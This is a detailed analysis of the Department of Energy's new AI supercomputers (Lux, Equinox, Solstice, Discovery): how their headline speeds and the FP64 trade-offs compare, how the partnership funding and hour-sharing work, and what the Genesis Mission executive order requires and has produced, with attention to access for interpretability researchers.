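DOE's delays are fairly ordinary for supercomputers, which laboratories often order before the chips exist. Equinox's delay is harder to explain this way, because its Blackwell chips were already on sale in October 2025.

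### Decoding the headline speeds

NVIDIA put the combined speed of Equinox and Solstice at 2,200 exaflops of "AI performance". That is about 1,000 times the score of the fastest machine on the June 2026 TOP500 list, 2.198 exaflops. HotHardware's *NVIDIA And Oracle Collaborate On Beastly 100K Blackwell GPU AI Supercomputer* said NVIDIA's number "deserves a little decoding" because the TOP500 list uses a different measure.

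Dividing the two machines' combined performance by their planned 110,000 GPUs gives 20 petaflops per GPU. But the Blackwell GPUs in Cech are rated at 10 petaflops in FP4, the fastest format they support. FP4 is also the smallest format, so using fewer bits can't explain the doubling.

The explanation is almost certainly sparsity. Neural networks multiply their inputs by large tables of parameters, and if a parameter is zero, the GPU can skip that multiplication. NVIDIA's GPUs can exploit this when the zeros follow a strict pattern, such as at least two in every group of four parameters. The GPU then does half the work, while the rating still counts all of it. NVIDIA's own specifications for the Blackwell GPU in its GB200 servers give these peak speeds, in petaflops:

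| Format | Without sparsity | With sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| FP4 | 10 | 20 |
| FP8 | 5 | 10 |
| 16-bit | 2.5 | 5 |

NVIDIA has used the larger numbers for other machines too. IT-Online lists an Italian system, IT4LIA, with over 8,000 GB200 GPUs at 82 exaflops for training and 164 for inference. That is about 10 and 20 petaflops per GPU, which match the FP8 and FP4 speeds with sparsity. A figure of "10 petaflops" could therefore mean either FP4 without sparsity or FP8 with it.

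Most open-weight models don't have zeros in the required pattern. Someone can create the pattern by deleting parameters and then retraining the model to repair the damage, which may be worthwhile for a company that wants cheaper answers. It defeats the purpose for an interpretability researcher, who would end up studying a different model. (Sparse autoencoders don't benefit automatically either. Their zeros are in the feature strengths and move around from token to token, whereas this shortcut normally needs zeros at fixed places in the parameters.)

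The researcher in the earlier experiment also used a 16-bit format. At 2.5 petaflops per GPU, the original Equinox and Solstice would together reach 275 exaflops, an eighth of the headline figure. Each GPU would be eight times as fast as an A100. At full speed, it would run a billion tokens through the 8-billion-parameter model in a little under two hours, compared with 14 hours on an A100.

OLCF states the number format for each of Lux's speeds. Its 40 exaflops in FP4 come to about 10 petaflops per GPU. AMD's FP4 rating for the MI355X does not rely on sparsity, so the chip is about as fast as a GB200's Blackwell GPU, even though NVIDIA's headline figure is twice as high. The next table compares the machines on the same basis. All its figures are theoretical peaks in exaflops, and those for Equinox and Solstice assume the GB200's version of Blackwell.

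| Machine | Company's or laboratory's figure | FP4 without sparsity | 16-bit without sparsity | FP64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | 40 | 40 | 10 | 0.32 |
| Equinox | 200 (its share of 2,200) | 100 | 25 | 0.4 |
| Solstice, as first announced | 2,000 (its share of 2,200) | 1,000 | 250 | 4 |

Lux has less total speed in 16-bit formats than Frontier, the older computer next to it. AMD rates each Frontier GPU at about 0.19 petaflops in these formats, and Frontier has nearly 79,000 of them, for a total of about 15 exaflops. Lux concentrates its speed in far fewer GPUs, each with more than four times as much memory, which makes it much more convenient for running one model on one node. A group that needs to process huge amounts of text with copies of a small model might do just as well on Frontier.

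In May 2026, NVIDIA raised the figure for Solstice alone to 5,000 exaflops. Buck gave this number in his talk for 100,000 Vera Rubin GPUs, or 50 petaflops each. NVIDIA rates Rubin at that speed for running a trained model in FP4, and a Blackwell GPU could not reach it. For training in FP4, NVIDIA rates Rubin at 35 petaflops, which would put Solstice at 3,500 exaflops. The number of GPUs has not changed, so the increase from 2,000 to 5,000 exaflops comes from the new chip.

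Buck added that 5,000 exaflops is five times the combined speed of the TOP500 list, which would put the list's total at 1,000 exaflops. This can't be right if he used the list's own FP64 scores. The fastest machine on the list at the time, El Capitan, scored 1.809 exaflops, and 500 copies of it would total only about 900. Buck may have converted the scores to a lower-precision format, but the company's account of his talk doesn't explain the comparison.

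NVIDIA also mixed two kinds of figure in a November 2025 announcement. It credited over 80 new scientific systems with a combined 4,500 exaflops of AI performance, then described one of them, Horizon in Texas, as a 300-petaflop machine. The two figures evidently measure different kinds of arithmetic, because otherwise Horizon, the largest academic supercomputer in the United States, would supply only one part in 15,000 of the total.

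To reach its peak rating, a GPU must also never wait for data. Lux reached 70% of its theoretical FP64 speed on the TOP500 test, which suits GPUs well. Interpretability code will probably be less efficient.

### The dispute over FP64

Simulation scientists need FP64 for much of their work, and they complain that the new machines offer far less of it than the headline figures suggest. The 2,200 exaflops given for Equinox and Solstice are about 4.4 exaflops in FP64, or one five-hundredth as much. Lux's score on the TOP500 test is a sixth of Frontier's.

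Chip design is one cause. A GPU has limited space for circuits, and companies that buy GPUs for AI have little use for 64-bit circuits. NVIDIA rates the H100, the generation before Blackwell, at 67 teraflops in FP64 (a teraflop is a thousandth of a petaflop), and the GB200's Blackwell GPU at about 40. It rates a later version, Blackwell Ultra, at a little over 1. AMD has made a similar trade. The MI355X in Lux can multiply matrices in FP64 at about 79 teraflops, roughly half the speed of the earlier MI300X.

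Lockwood (2025), in *SC'25 recap*, wrote that the year's main supercomputing conference was the first at which he saw scientists, system designers and managers having to make real trade-offs between simulation and AI, and he thought they were "beginning to choose AI". He also noticed that the TOP500 ranking no longer dominated the conversation. This is one attendee's impression, and he works for VAST Data, which sells storage for AI systems. But DOE's purchases fit his impression, since it announced Equinox and Solstice with an AI speed but no FP64 speed.

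The loss for simulation is smaller than the ratings suggest, partly because Lux's low FP64 score is mainly due to its small number of GPUs. Each of them reached about 55 teraflops on the TOP500 test, compared with about 17 for each Frontier GPU. A simulation that fits on a few nodes could therefore run faster on Lux than on Frontier, even though Lux as a whole is much slower.

Second, many simulations spend most of their time fetching numbers from memory. TOP500 also publishes a test called HPCG, which does more of this fetching. LineShine, the Chinese machine at the top of both rankings in June 2026, reached 22 petaflops on HPCG, 1% of its speed on the main test. Simulations limited by memory can gain more from faster memory than from extra FP64 circuits, and the memory in AI chips has become much faster.

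Some programs really do need the arithmetic, though, and for these NVIDIA has promoted software that imitates FP64 with smaller numbers. The idea is to split each long number into several short pieces:

*x* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *xₖ*

*y* = *y*₁ + *y*₂ + … + *yₖ*

The product *xy* is then the sum of all the products *xᵢyⱼ*. The GPU's fast low-precision circuits can calculate each product, and the program adds the results. With eight pieces per number, this takes up to 64 small multiplications instead of one large one. A GB200's Blackwell GPU does 8-bit arithmetic about 125 times as fast as FP64, so the method can still be faster.

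The imitation works best for multiplying large matrices, which the low-precision circuits are designed to do. A simulation that does many separate small calculations gains little. Scientists also have to check that the imitation is accurate enough for their problem, particularly if it combines very large and very small numbers.

Nick Wright of NERSC told R&D World that his team was trying to balance the "competing needs" of simulation and AI in Doudna's design. He expected Doudna to be ten times better than Perlmutter on scientific applications. If it achieves this on real programs, many NERSC users may not care which circuits perform the calculations.

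NVIDIA has also begun to advertise FP64 again. *Nvidia Vera Rubin delivers supercomputers for science* (Davison, 2026) reported in June that the company was promoting Vera Rubin for its "native" FP64 performance, which uses dedicated circuits instead of emulation. In November, NVIDIA previewed a separate chip for simulation, Rubin HPC. *At SC26, Nvidia debuts new Rubin HPC chip, scientific research libraries* (Deutscher, 2026) says it will have more than 50,000 of NVIDIA's general-purpose cores, compared with about 28,000 in the standard Rubin GPU. The decision to design a separate chip suggests that the standard one does not satisfy NVIDIA's scientific customers.

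Buck also cited AI in arguing for NVIDIA's new chip. He said that faster simulations would help AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, to test their ideas. Lockwood (2026) reported in *SC'26 recap* that users had started running the coding agents Claude Code and Codex at supercomputing centres before most centres were ready for them. He described a study by Zheng and colleagues at Harvard, who sampled activity on login nodes five times a second. They found that agents ran file-handling commands 49 times as often as people did and used the shared computers much like a private laptop. Centres are now writing rules and adding software to manage the agents.

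The move away from FP64 is almost entirely good for interpretability researchers, who have little use for it. They may still have to share the machines with simulation scientists who have no other machines to use. NVIDIA does not plan to ship Rubin HPC until 2028, when Oak Ridge also expects Discovery.

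## Who pays for the partnership machines and how their hours are divided

DOE is buying Discovery outright, but it let AMD pay part of the cost of Lux in return for part of its computing time. Half of Lux's hours go to AMD and other paying customers, so a researcher without millions of dollars can apply for time only in the other half.

### Buying a machine or sharing one

In an ordinary purchase, a laboratory publishes its requirements, companies submit competing offers, and the winner gets a contract. DOE pays for the machine and decides who uses it. Discovery and Doudna are both ordinary purchases. According to Lockwood, Discovery's procurement first became public in 2023. Oak Ridge expects the machine in 2028 and its first users in 2029, so the process should take about six years.

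DOE introduced the partnership model in *Energy Department Announces New Public-Private Partnership Model, Two Supercomputers* (2025), with Lux as its first example. A company invests alongside DOE, and the two share the computing power. The department said this would cut the time needed to set up a supercomputer "from years to months".

Officials have described the arrangement inconsistently, so the word "partnership" in a DOE statement doesn't establish who paid for a machine. One official said that DOE would host the computers while the companies provided the machines and the capital, according to The Star's *US Department of Energy forms $1 billion supercomputer and AI partnership* (2025). The article applied this to both Oak Ridge machines, Lux and Discovery, although DOE had announced Discovery as a traditional procurement. The description doesn't quite fit Lux either, because OLCF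 describes AMD as "co-investing with DOE". That December, DOE's under secretary for science gave Congress Solstice and Discovery as two examples of the department's new AI supercomputer partnerships in Gil (2025), *Testimony of the Honorable Dr. Darío Gil*.

AMD (2025) did not say how the $1 billion for Lux and Discovery divides between private and public money, or between the two machines.

Oracle's part in Lux is also unclear. AMD named Oracle's cloud business as a co-developer, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL, AMD and HPE to deliver DOE's newest AI supercomputers* (2025) said Lux would use Oracle's cloud infrastructure. Lockwood noticed that all references to Oracle disappeared around early 2026. OLCF's current terms mention only AMD as an investor.

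### How Lux's hours are divided

Lux offers 3.5 million node-hours a year, the equivalent of 400 nodes running continuously. Lux has more than 500 nodes, so the total probably allows for maintenance, breakdowns and gaps between jobs.

Half of the node-hours, 1.75 million a year, are for the Genesis Mission. Each node has eight GPUs, so this comes to 14 million GPU-hours. In the earlier example, training ten autoencoders for each of a model's 32 layers took about 2,800 GPU-hours on much older GPUs. The Genesis half would be enough for about 5,000 projects of that size a year if none of it were needed for fusion, materials science and the programme's other work.

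The other half is for paid use. AMD will use some of it to develop and test its products, and will offer some to new public or private partners, whom it will help get good performance from the machine. OLCF doesn't say how much will go to each use. Lockwood believes AMD buys its hours from the laboratory at roughly what they cost to provide, which would make AMD a large customer as well as an investor.

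Selling time on a public machine is an established practice. Department of Energy (DOE) rules for user facilities, the research centres it opens to outsiders, require merit review of proposed work. Researchers who intend to publish their results pay nothing, while those doing proprietary work must cover its full cost. Lux is unusual because DOE set aside half the machine in advance for paying users.

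The smallest purchase is 175,000 node-hours per six months, or 1.4 million GPU-hours. A customer could use 40 nodes continuously for that period, or 400 nodes (3,200 GPUs) for 18 days. Projects can start in any month and last from six months to five years. This flexibility is valuable to a company that only occasionally needs 3,200 GPUs at once, because renting a cluster that large usually means paying for it between experiments too.

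The paid half is 875,000 node-hours every six months, enough for only five such customers making the minimum purchase, even if AMD uses none of it.

### What the smallest purchase might cost

OLCF charges paying customers the "DOE User Facility rate", but does not state the dollar amount with Lux's other terms. Each $1 charged per GPU-hour adds $1.4 million to the minimum bill.

Each GPU-hour that customers use might cost roughly $1.57 to provide, before staff and buildings. This assumes that each GPU, with its share of the server, network and storage, costs $50,000 and lasts five years, and that customers use 80% of its hours. The hardware then costs about $1.43 per GPU-hour. If each GPU accounts for 2 kilowatts, including the rest of the node and the cooling, electricity at 7 cents a kilowatt-hour adds 14 cents. These figures are assumptions, and the hardware price in particular could be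 well off.

The next table compares this estimate with Sarı's median cloud prices for November 2026. The B200 is closest in speed to Lux's MI355X, although the MI355X has more memory.

| Basis for the price | Per GPU-hour | Bill for 1.4 million GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated cost of Lux, without staff and buildings | $1.57 | $2.2 million |
| H100 in the cloud | $3.92 | $5.5 million |
| H200 in the cloud | $4.61 | $6.5 million |
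| B200 in the cloud | $7.99 | $11.2 million |

A cloud company would probably give a discount to a customer spending millions of dollars, so the real gap may be smaller. But the rate for Lux could be lower than the estimate too. If AMD has already paid for some of the hardware, DOE might charge only for running it, and electricity for the smallest purchase would cost about $200,000.

Even so, the paid half is a poor fit for a university group. The minimum purchase is 500 times as much computing as the autoencoder project needed, and OLCF mentions no smaller package. Several groups could perhaps buy time together, but someone would first have to organise the purchase and sign the contract.

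On the same assumptions, 4,000 GPUs would cost about $200 million. That would leave around $800 million of the announced total for Discovery, so most of the "$1 billion partnership" may be an ordinary government purchase.

### The terms for Equinox and Solstice

Much less is public about the two large machines at Argonne. Department of Energy officials promised "shared investments and shared computing power between government and industry", but did not announce a price or how the hours would be divided. Marshall (2025) reported in *DOE teams with Oracle, Nvidia to build its largest AI supercomputer* that the department did not respond to a request for comment.

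Solstice and Equinox may have different terms. NVIDIA said that Solstice would use the partnership model, "including industry investments and use cases", but did not say this of Equinox. The phrase "use cases" suggests that companies will run their own work on Solstice, as AMD does on Lux. But DOE presented the whole collaboration as an example of its new model.

The partners also did not say who would own the hardware. Lockwood thinks Equinox is an Oracle "dedicated region", a product in which Oracle installs and runs its cloud inside a customer's building. In that case, DOE might be paying for a service that runs on Oracle's equipment. But he guessed the same about Lux, and OLCF now says it operates Lux itself on DOE's behalf.

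According to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility, Argonne's three smaller systems come from an older partnership that does not include Oracle.

The public share of Solstice is the most important missing number. If DOE got half, as it does on Lux, public research would have the equivalent of 50,000 GPUs, compared with about 2,000 on Lux. A 2% share would match Lux's public half, with newer GPUs. Researchers could therefore benefit from Solstice even if DOE negotiated only a small share, provided the machine gets built and the public share is open to outsiders.

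### Oracle's interim cloud access

In the first of the partnership's three phases, Oracle also promised DOE immediate access to cloud computers with NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, for use by scientists "from Argonne and across the country." The announcement did not specify how many GPUs were included, how long the access would last, or whether DOE would pay for it.

Microsoft said in July 2026 that it would contribute $60 million to the Genesis Mission, according to Burt (2026) in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*. Of this, $40 million is credit for cloud computing and AI services over three years, and the remaining $20 million pays for engineering and support.

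At the median B200 price, $40 million buys 5 million GPU-hours, or about 190 GPUs running for three years. The Genesis half of Lux provides nearly three times as many GPU-hours in a single year. Credits also cost Microsoft less than their face value, because it sets the prices. Similarly, AMD's investment in Lux cost it less than the stated amount if AMD counts its own chips at the price it would charge a customer.

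### Does the partnership model save time and money?

Supporters of the model say it is faster. While Oak Ridge was still building Lux, StorageReview's *AMD's Lux Becomes the First Genesis Mission Supercomputer* reported that funded projects would probably start in October 2026, a year after the announcement. That is somewhat longer than the "months" DOE implied, but much shorter than Discovery's six years.

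The comparison is too favorable to the partnership, though, because Lux is a fairly small machine with a GPU that AMD was already selling, whereas Discovery needs a new generation of chips. An ordinary competition for a machine like Lux might have taken well under six years. The Argonne partnership has also failed to deliver Equinox on time.

A company partner may also help a laboratory get current chips. Lockwood wrote in late 2025 that scientific centres were "second in line" for Blackwell GPUs, behind the large AI data centres. The first NVIDIA-based machine to pass an exaflop on the TOP500 test did so that November, using a three-year-old generation of GPUs. NVIDIA and Oracle have more influence over who gets chips than Argonne does, but there is no visible sign yet that this has helped Equinox.

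Splitting the cost of a machine with a company does not necessarily save DOE money. If a machine costs $200 million and a company pays half in return for half the hours, DOE gets as much computing for its $100 million as it would from buying a machine half the size. DOE saves only if the company pays more than its share, gets the hardware for less, or covers fixed costs that DOE would have had anyway. AMD might well pay more than its share, since it gains a large test system and publicity, but outsiders cannot check whether DOE saves money without the contract's figures.

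A single project can briefly use most of a shared machine, which is an advantage over a smaller public one, but few interpretability projects need this.

Critics also dispute where DOE's part of the money comes from. Lockwood pointed out that the Genesis order contained no new funding, and feared that money for the leading scientific supercomputers would gradually go to commercial AI data centres instead. *Energy Secretary Takes Heat in First House Science Hearing* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, later accused DOE of imposing a "Genesis tax" on its other research. Energy Secretary Chris Wright replied that the programme takes nothing away from other fields because all of them can use its AI tools.

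Wright's reply shows that other fields might benefit, but not that they will keep their budgets. At the same hearing, he defended a proposed 54% cut to biological and environmental research by saying it would move money to where it would have the most impact. Since then, the White House has announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments to expand the Genesis Mission. Burt doesn't say how much of this is new money or how much is for computers. Lockwood's fear has not come true so far, as DOE is still buying Discovery and planning Helios, a successor to Aurora, for 2028.

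### Competition, secrecy and public land

DOE contrasted Lux with the "competitive procurement process" for Discovery. Lockwood heard from colleagues at government centres and cloud companies that the partnerships had been negotiated far outside the usual channels, and that the staff who had to deliver the machines were still working out what was possible. Without competing offers, DOE has less evidence that it got a good deal.

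In December 2025, Foster and April McClain Delaney, a Democratic congresswoman from Maryland, urged Gil not to limit partnerships to a select group of companies. Gil agreed, according to MeriTalk. By July 2026 the Genesis Mission's consortium included 157 private companies. This only partly answers the complaint, because joining a consortium is not the same as getting a chance to bid for a supercomputer. A better defence is that a full competition takes time, and a machine loses much of its value for AI if it arrives two years late.

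Companies often have reasons to keep prices confidential, particularly when they give one customer a discount, but those reasons don't explain why the public share of Solstice should be secret. OLCF has published how Lux's hours are divided, the smallest purchase and who operates the machine, without revealing what AMD paid. Argonne could do the same, perhaps once its machines are closer to opening.

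Ordinary purchases can also leave DOE dependent on suppliers. AMD and HPE built Frontier, and researchers there have had to adapt their software to AMD's platform. A partnership adds another risk if the company owns the machine, because the company could raise its price or leave when the agreement ends. This risk seems modest at Oak Ridge, since OLCF runs Lux in its own building. At Argonne it depends on the ownership terms. DOE has at least divided its partnerships between AMD and NVIDIA, so neither supplies all of its new machines.

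The dispute over land and electricity will probably grow with Solstice. If each of its 100,000 GPUs draws at least a kilowatt, as NVIDIA's recent chips can, they will need at least 100 megawatts, not counting cooling. DOE had already asked companies about building AI data centres on its land, including a 110-acre site at Argonne that could support up to 1 gigawatt and a 100-acre site at Oak Ridge that could support up to 800 megawatts. Lockwood speculated that cloud companies might build there, sell most of the computing commercially and give DOE some of it in return. Laboratories could then pay perhaps $100 million a year for a cloud company's space, power and cooling, instead of spending a similar amount on their own supercomputer. He stressed that he might be "wildly wrong".

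At the December hearing, Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, said that data centres had already raised his energy bill. Gil told the committee that DOE was working towards a "renaissance" in nuclear and fusion energy, with fusion power plants in the early 2030s. Equinox should be running years before then. Charging companies the full cost of the electricity and grid connections they use would be a more direct answer, and DOE's rules already require this for proprietary work at its user facilities. The contract will determine whether those rules cover the companies' share of Solstice.

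## What the Genesis Mission order requires and what has been built

President Trump signed Executive Order 14363 on 24 November 2025, four weeks after DOE announced the last of its eight new machines for open research. The order made the machines part of a larger programme and set DOE a series of deadlines, but it provided no money.

*Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the order published in the Federal Register, describes the mission as a national effort to "accelerate the application of AI for transformative scientific discovery". It compares the task's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The energy secretary is responsible for the work inside DOE, and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, coordinates the other agencies. Darío Gil, DOE's under secretary for science, directs the programme. *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis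 Mission' to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025) reports that DOE also wants to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade.

### The Platform and the American Science Cloud

Most of the order concerns the American Science and Security Platform, which is supposed to connect DOE's computers, data and laboratories. It has six components:

1. supercomputers and secure cloud computing, for simulations and for training and running large AI models
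2. AI frameworks, including agents that explore designs, evaluate experiments and automate routine work
3. computational tools, such as predictive models, simulations and programs that optimise a design
4. foundation models for particular sciences
5. secure access to datasets, whether public, proprietary or generated by computer
6. tools for experiments and manufacturing that AI can direct, such as robotic laboratories

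*Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reports that DOE announced the first $320 million in December 2025 for AI projects largely at its own laboratories. One part of the plan is the American Science Cloud, a shared online environment for hosting and distributing AI models and data. The think tank IFP expected the Platform's datasets, models, computers and automated laboratories to become part of this cloud. But in mid-2026, IFP's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* still described it as "to-be-built".

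DOE showed the Platform at a summit in Washington on 22 July 2026. The demonstration followed several delays and was a pre-recorded video, which disappointed some of the audience, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026). In the system shown, a researcher signs in with an account from their institution, picks an AI model and generates a key for it, without arranging a purchase. The researcher can then connect the model to simulation agents, laboratory datasets and other tools. Gina Tourassi of Oak Ridge said that the teams had spent several months on the technical and administrative problems of the shared sign-in.

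More than 450 people later attended a hackathon to start moving their scientific work onto the Platform, according to the Department of Energy. The data component is further from complete. In November 2026, Gil said that getting existing datasets ready for AI still required "a huge amount of effort" (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). The computing component is also incomplete because Solstice is only planned.

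The key gives a chemist convenient access to a model's answers, but like Argonne's inference service, it probably won't let an interpretability researcher attach a hook to the model. The Platform also offers time on the supercomputers themselves, although the order requires strict vetting of anyone who uses it.

### The deadlines

The order's six main deadlines, counted from the day of signing, fell on these dates:

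| Deadline | DOE's task | Public result |
|---|---|---|
| 23 January 2026 (60 days) | Send the White House a list of at least 20 challenges | List of 26, announced on 12 February |
| 22 February 2026 (90 days) | Identify available computing, storage and networks | Order requires no publication |
| 24 March 2026 (120 days) | Identify the first data and models, and plan how to add more datasets securely | Order requires no publication |
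| 22 July 2026 (240 days) | Review the laboratories' capacity for AI-directed experiments and manufacturing | Order requires no publication |
| 21 August 2026 (270 days) | Seek to demonstrate a first working version of the Platform on at least one challenge | Video demonstration on 22 July |
| 24 November 2026 (one year) | Report to the president | Order requires no publication |

DOE probably met the 270-day deadline, with 30 days to spare. The order required DOE only to "seek to demonstrate" the Platform, and only if it had the money. However, the demonstration was supposed to serve at least one of the national challenges, and FedScoop's account mentions a complex scientific workflow without linking it to a particular challenge.

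DOE published its list of challenges 20 days after the deadline, in *Energy Department Announces 26 Genesis Mission Science and Technology Challenges* (2026). But the order only required DOE to submit a list to Kratsios, so the department may have submitted it on time and published it later.

A lack of public documents for the 90-, 120- and 240-day tasks would not prove that DOE missed the deadlines. As some of them approached, an official said that DOE would meet its goals "on an ongoing basis", according to FedScoop's *Energy official says agency will deliver Genesis Mission goals*. That could mean continuous work instead of a finished document on each date. Some of the work is visible in DOE's *Infrastructure Team Fact Sheet*, which describes a plan to protect data and models at different levels of secrecy. This plan overlaps with the 120-day task.

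The annual report would be the most useful document for outsiders because it must cover the Platform's operational status, how far the laboratories share their computers, who uses the Platform, and the scientific results and partnerships it has produced. By early December, the programme's website had a section about its first year, but that doesn't replace the report. Outsiders can't force DOE to meet any of the deadlines, because the order creates no rights enforceable in court.

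The order also gave Kratsios 30 days from receiving DOE's list to review it and coordinate a longer one with other agencies. The White House announced 18 challenges on 22 July, about five months after his deadline if DOE submitted its list on time. Seven have the same or nearly the same titles as challenges on DOE's list. The others include childhood cancer, veterans' health and the analysis of old data from space missions.

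### From 26 challenges to 297 projects

DOE's challenges cover subjects such as fusion, critical minerals, the electric grid, particle physics and nuclear weapons. Some have numerical targets. For nuclear power, DOE wants to at least halve the time needed to deploy reactors and cut their operating costs by more than 50%. Others are much vaguer. The challenge on cleaning up nuclear waste relies on the delayed Equinox supercomputer.

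According to IFP, DOE drew its list of 26 challenges largely from projects its laboratories already had. The reactor challenge, for example, builds on Idaho National Laboratory's work on digital twins, which are computer models that imitate a real installation. Starting from existing work is quicker, but makes it harder to tell what the programme has added. IFP also thought that 26 challenges were too many, and pointed out that the Manhattan Project had one goal. It urged DOE to choose a few, and to decide whether its priority was solving them or building a platform for all scientists. The programme has since added more agencies and challenges.

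To bring in outside partners, DOE first signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and NVIDIA. In February 2026 it set up the Genesis Mission Consortium. The partner organisation TechWerx runs it, according to DOE's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2026). The consortium helps members find partners and apply for funding, and has working groups on AI models, data, computing and robotics.

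In July, it had 41 companies, nonprofits and philanthropic organisations as members, in addition to DOE's 17 laboratories and five nuclear security sites, according to the Department of Energy (2026). Gil put the membership at about 70 in November. Burt's figure of 157 private companies probably refers to the companies in the first group of funded projects, since it matches DOE's count of those.

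Partners had promised more than $800 million by July, and Wilkinson reported $2.5 billion from industry by November. These totals include computing credits and access to AI models as well as cash. As with Microsoft's credits, the promises may cost the companies much less than their stated value.

In March 2026, DOE invited teams to apply for $293 million in funding, and it received thousands of applications. On 22 July it selected 278 projects. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four, according to DOE's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). The largest is a three-year, $60 million project on nuclear energy. Most of the others are Phase I projects, which are for small teams. FedScoop reported that DOE had allocated $250 million by then, which would leave an average of less than $700,000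 for each of the other 277 projects.

Phase II is for larger teams and longer projects, and requires laboratories and companies to work with universities or other nonprofits. In October, DOE announced 12 Phase II awards totalling $159 million, or about $13 million each, and six more in Phase I. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) gives a first-year total of 297 projects. The awards in the two announcements add up to 296, so DOE may have added one project in between.

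The July and October figures add up to $409 million, well over the original $293 million. Either DOE found more money, or FedScoop's $250 million already included some of the October awards.

"Super Intelligence" (SI) in the October title does not refer to a new kind of system. In September, the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) promised benefits from the programme's "AI platforms and partnerships". By December, the department had changed "AI" to "SI" in the same sentence.

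### What the $5 billion refers to

The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes the total as "Federal commitments". More than 15 agencies are to contribute research awards, funding opportunities, datasets and research facilities. The announcement gives no breakdown, so the total could include the value of facilities and data that the agencies already had.

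At least some of the money seems to come from existing budgets. The Department of the Interior's *Interior Highlights Scientific Leadership Supporting the Genesis Mission* counts about $110 million for data and research in fiscal years 2025 and 2026. Fiscal 2025 ended on 30 September 2025, almost two months before Trump signed the order. If the $5 billion includes Interior's sum, the department budgeted some of it before the programme existed.

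DOE originally offered $293 million for its projects, about 6% of the $5 billion. The two figures are easy to confuse. Skinner (2026), for example, wrote that the 278 awards share up to $5 billion. That would allow an average of $18 million per project, more than the average Phase II award.

On the day of the announcement, Kratsios told lawmakers that total federal research funding was set to fall in 2027, according to Kovac (2026), *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*. The $5 billion is therefore best understood as a measure of how much federal activity now has the Genesis label, not as an increase in the science budget.

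### AI for science and the science of AI

A fusion team might train a neural network to predict when the hot gas in a reactor will become unstable, and judge it by how accurate its predictions are. An interpretability researcher could study how the same network makes those predictions, for example whether it has learned some of the physics or relies on a quirk of one reactor's sensors. The researcher's work succeeds if it finds an explanation, even if the predictions get no better.

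The Genesis Mission funds work like the fusion team's. None of the 26 challenges in the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* is about how AI models work or how to make them reliable in general. The closest subjects are the data centres and chips that AI runs on. The White House's 18 challenges do not include the study of AI models either, and the fellowships in the executive order are for applying AI to scientific fields.

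Interpretability and reliability do come up as qualities that DOE wants in its tools:

| Challenge | What DOE wants from the AI |
|---|---|
| Nuclear energy | "Explainable" tools for designing and running reactors |
| New materials | Learning systems that are "interpretable" and "trustworthy" |
| Nuclear emergencies | Rigorous red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system fail) and human approval that others can audit |
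| Nuclear proliferation | Continuous testing and red-teaming |
| Safety rules at nuclear sites | Ways to verify and test the AI's output |

Meeting these requirements would take research, and "interpretable" is an ambitious requirement. But DOE gives no method or test for it, so a team could easily satisfy the wording with a simple chart of which inputs affected a prediction.

DOE also expects some challenges to improve AI itself. It hopes that work on biology will help AI reason about long chains of causes, and that work on particle accelerators will improve AI's estimates of its own uncertainty. These advances in capability might make a model more reliable, but they would not necessarily help anyone understand it.

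Judging by DOE's descriptions, at least nine of the 12 Phase II awards also fund projects that apply AI to other subjects. Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building a digital twin of its fusion device, MIT is speeding up calculations in particle physics, and Fermilab is designing chips for extreme conditions. The University of California San Diego is enlarging a database of RNA structures for training new models.

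Some of the smaller projects may be different. According to IFP, the call for applications listed 21 priority areas that only partly overlapped with the 26 challenges, and one of the nearly 300 teams could well be studying the reliability of AI agents. But DOE says the July projects are meant to develop "AI-enabled scientific workflows", a description that probably doesn't cover research on how a language model represents deception.

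A few activities outside the awards come closer to interpretability research. One of the consortium's working groups works on developing and validating AI models. DOE has also released public software that helps researchers build, evaluate and improve AI systems. But validation and evaluation mostly show whether a system gives good answers, not why it gives them. In August, DOE opened applications for a Genesis Open Models Initiative. If this leads to new open-weight models, interpretability researchers will at least have more models to study.

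There is a reasonable case for leaving interpretability out, because scientists can often check an AI system's suggestion without understanding the system. For example, they can make a material it proposes and measure it. The day after the programme's launch, Gil and the Stanford physicist Kathryn Moler argued in *Science* that scientists should use AI to produce verifiable results, with their data, methods and code open to scrutiny. McKenzie quotes this as a possible guide to Gil's thinking. Scientists can meet much of that standard without looking inside the model.

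This works less well for some of DOE's own challenges. An AI system helping write the safety analysis for a nuclear site could leave out a rare hazard, and nobody can cause an accident to test the analysis. Tests on old documents would catch some mistakes. Interpretability methods, if good enough, could reveal others by showing what the system relied on.

The omission may also reflect how the government has divided the work. The AI Action Plan gave interpretability to agencies other than the Department of Energy, which has the largest new computers. The Genesis order cites the plan only for its call to invest in AI-enabled science.

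Interpretability researchers may find it easiest to get access through a scientific project. If the fusion team's network predicts instabilities better than any existing theory, working out how it does so could teach physicists something new, and DOE would have an obvious reason to fund the work. But the findings would come from a specialised model of plasma and might not apply to the general-purpose language models that safety researchers worry about most.

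### Whether other research is paying for the programme

The order came with no funding, so DOE had to find the money elsewhere. IFP counted $320 million in awards for the Platform and $294 million for the challenges. It reported that most of this came from DOE's regular budget or from funds that the laboratories can spend on research they choose. Some came from a 2025 budget law, which gave DOE $150 million for civilian AI research and $115 million for its nuclear security arm.

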